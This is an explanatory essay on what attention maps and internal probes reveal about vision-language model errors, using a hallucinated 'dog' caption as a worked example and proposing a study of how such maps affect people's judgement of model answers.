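A model scores 100% if it reports three differences when there are three, even if it has found none of them. The next prompt repeats the model's count and asks it to find that many, which could encourage it to make some up. The gap between the two scores could therefore arise because the model guesses, as well as because it misdescribes what it attended to.

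Contradictions are easier to interpret. Lv and colleagues asked each model whether the two pictures were the same and, separately, whether they were different. GPT-4o gave contradictory answers for 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones. Researchers can run this check on any model, including closed ones whose attention isn't available.

### A dog that isn't in the photograph

Suppose a photograph shows a man on a park bench with a leash beside him, and a model writes "A man sits on a bench with his dog". There is no dog. The maps and tests for "dog" could give any of these results, with invented numbers:

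| Result | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is brightest on the leash | The leash may have led the model to write "dog" | Whether the model would write "dog" without it |
| Attention is brightest on empty sky | The bright patch is probably an attention sink | Where the word came from |
| "Dog" never gets a probability above 0.04 in any image token | The model probably invented the dog | Why it did so |
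| Tokens on a dark bush decode to "dog" with a probability of 0.6 | The model probably mistook the bush for a dog | Whether the caption depended on those tokens |
| "Dog" disappears when the leash is hidden | The model needed the leash to write "dog" | Whether it also needed the park or the bench |
| The model still predicts "dog" after the same words with a blank image | The preceding words are enough to produce "dog" | Whether the photograph also contributed |

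Anyone with the photograph can see that the dog is missing, so the maps are more useful for finding out why the model reported one. The cause affects the remedy. If the leash is responsible, training on photographs of leashes without dogs might help. If the model mistook a bush for a dog, a sharper crop of the bush is worth trying. Internal confidence is useful for choosing which of thousands of captions a person should check.

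### Whether maps help the people who read them

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* recommends against showing attention maps to users as a sign of trustworthiness. The advice is sensible with regard to sharpness, but the study had no human subjects, so it doesn't show how people respond to the maps. They might ignore the sharpness and check the location, or trust any answer that comes with a picture. The second possibility matters because, in the chest X-ray audit, Qwen3-VL's attention matched the radiologists' boxes better than the evidence its answers seemed to depend on.

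A controlled study would ask people to judge whether a model's answers are right, with some seeing no map, some the real map and some a map taken from another picture. It would have to report right and wrong answers separately, because an overall score can hide a loss of caution. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and people respond like this:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements overall |
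|---|---|---|---|
| Without a map | 80% | 60% | 76% |
| With a map | 90% | 40% | 80% |

In this invented example, the map raises the overall score by four points but lowers the share of the model's errors that people catch from 60% to 40%. If a map from another picture had the same effect, people would be responding to the presence of a map rather than to what it marks.
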